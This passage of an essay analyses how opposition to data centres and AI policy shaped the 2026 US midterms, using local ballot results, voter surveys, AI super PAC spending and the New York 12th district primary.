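Voters had a more direct say on data centres. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped companies build them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

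This is an impressive record, but the 41 places were not a random sample of the country, because residents are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where a company wants to build and opposition is already strong. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Cato generally opposes regulation, but both points are fair.

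Voters also had many reasons to oppose data centres that had nothing to do with extinction. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about having one built in their community, and 65% of all respondents and 52% of Republicans were opposed. The researchers' article for Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), gives the reasons people offered in their own words. The environment came up most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), a broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility bills (10%).

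Distrust of AI may still have influenced people who gave other reasons. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. At the panel Mills reports on, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that warnings from AI executives about job losses and other risks had added to people's anxieties. If he is right, direct statements by the heads of AI companies helped to block data centres those companies need. But nobody has tested this, and worry about local power bills could also make people think worse of AI.

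### Races where AI was prominent

Democrats won control of Congress, and several of their winning candidates had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race and Gina Hinojosa in the race for governor of Texas. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped the party win. The August survey offers some support. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition to data centres was still linked to planning to vote for a Democrat after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

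The survey can't show which came first. Some people may have chosen Democrats because of data centres, while others may have turned against data centres because Democrats they already supported were attacking them. Other issues also helped Democrats more than data centres did. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) describes a survey of voters in all 50 states in which inflation, corruption and dissatisfaction with Trump hurt Republicans. About two in ten Texas voters said that inflation had caused their family severe hardship, and roughly three-quarters of them backed the Democrat for the Senate.

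Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, illustrate the difficulty. Both had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

Campaign spending on AI is also hard to interpret. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI-linked super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. Most of the spending came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic.

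In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The swing against Republicans explains her loss more simply than voters' opinions about AI do, because most Republicans supported in the closest races by either the AI industry's network or the one that wants stronger safeguards lost.

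The June primary in New York's 12th congressional district came closest to a test of AI safety as a campaign issue, because voters in a primary can't choose between candidates by party. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had led the passage of New York's AI safety law, made the subject central to his campaign. He lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. AI-related groups spent over $27 million on the race, including more than $8 million opposing Bores, and most of the rest supported him.

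The result doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety. Lasher campaigned on it too, and in his victory speech he said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company involved. The retiring congressman and the governor also endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave at least $10 million in support. The ads against Bores attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, not for wanting to regulate AI. Transformer adds that the ads may have helped Bores by making him better known.

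Votes cast for other reasons can still change AI policy. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that the new Democratic majorities make strong legislation much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that mandates testing of the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it. If that happens, politicians will have acted on an issue that almost no voter ranked first, perhaps because they had read the polls on what the public fears.
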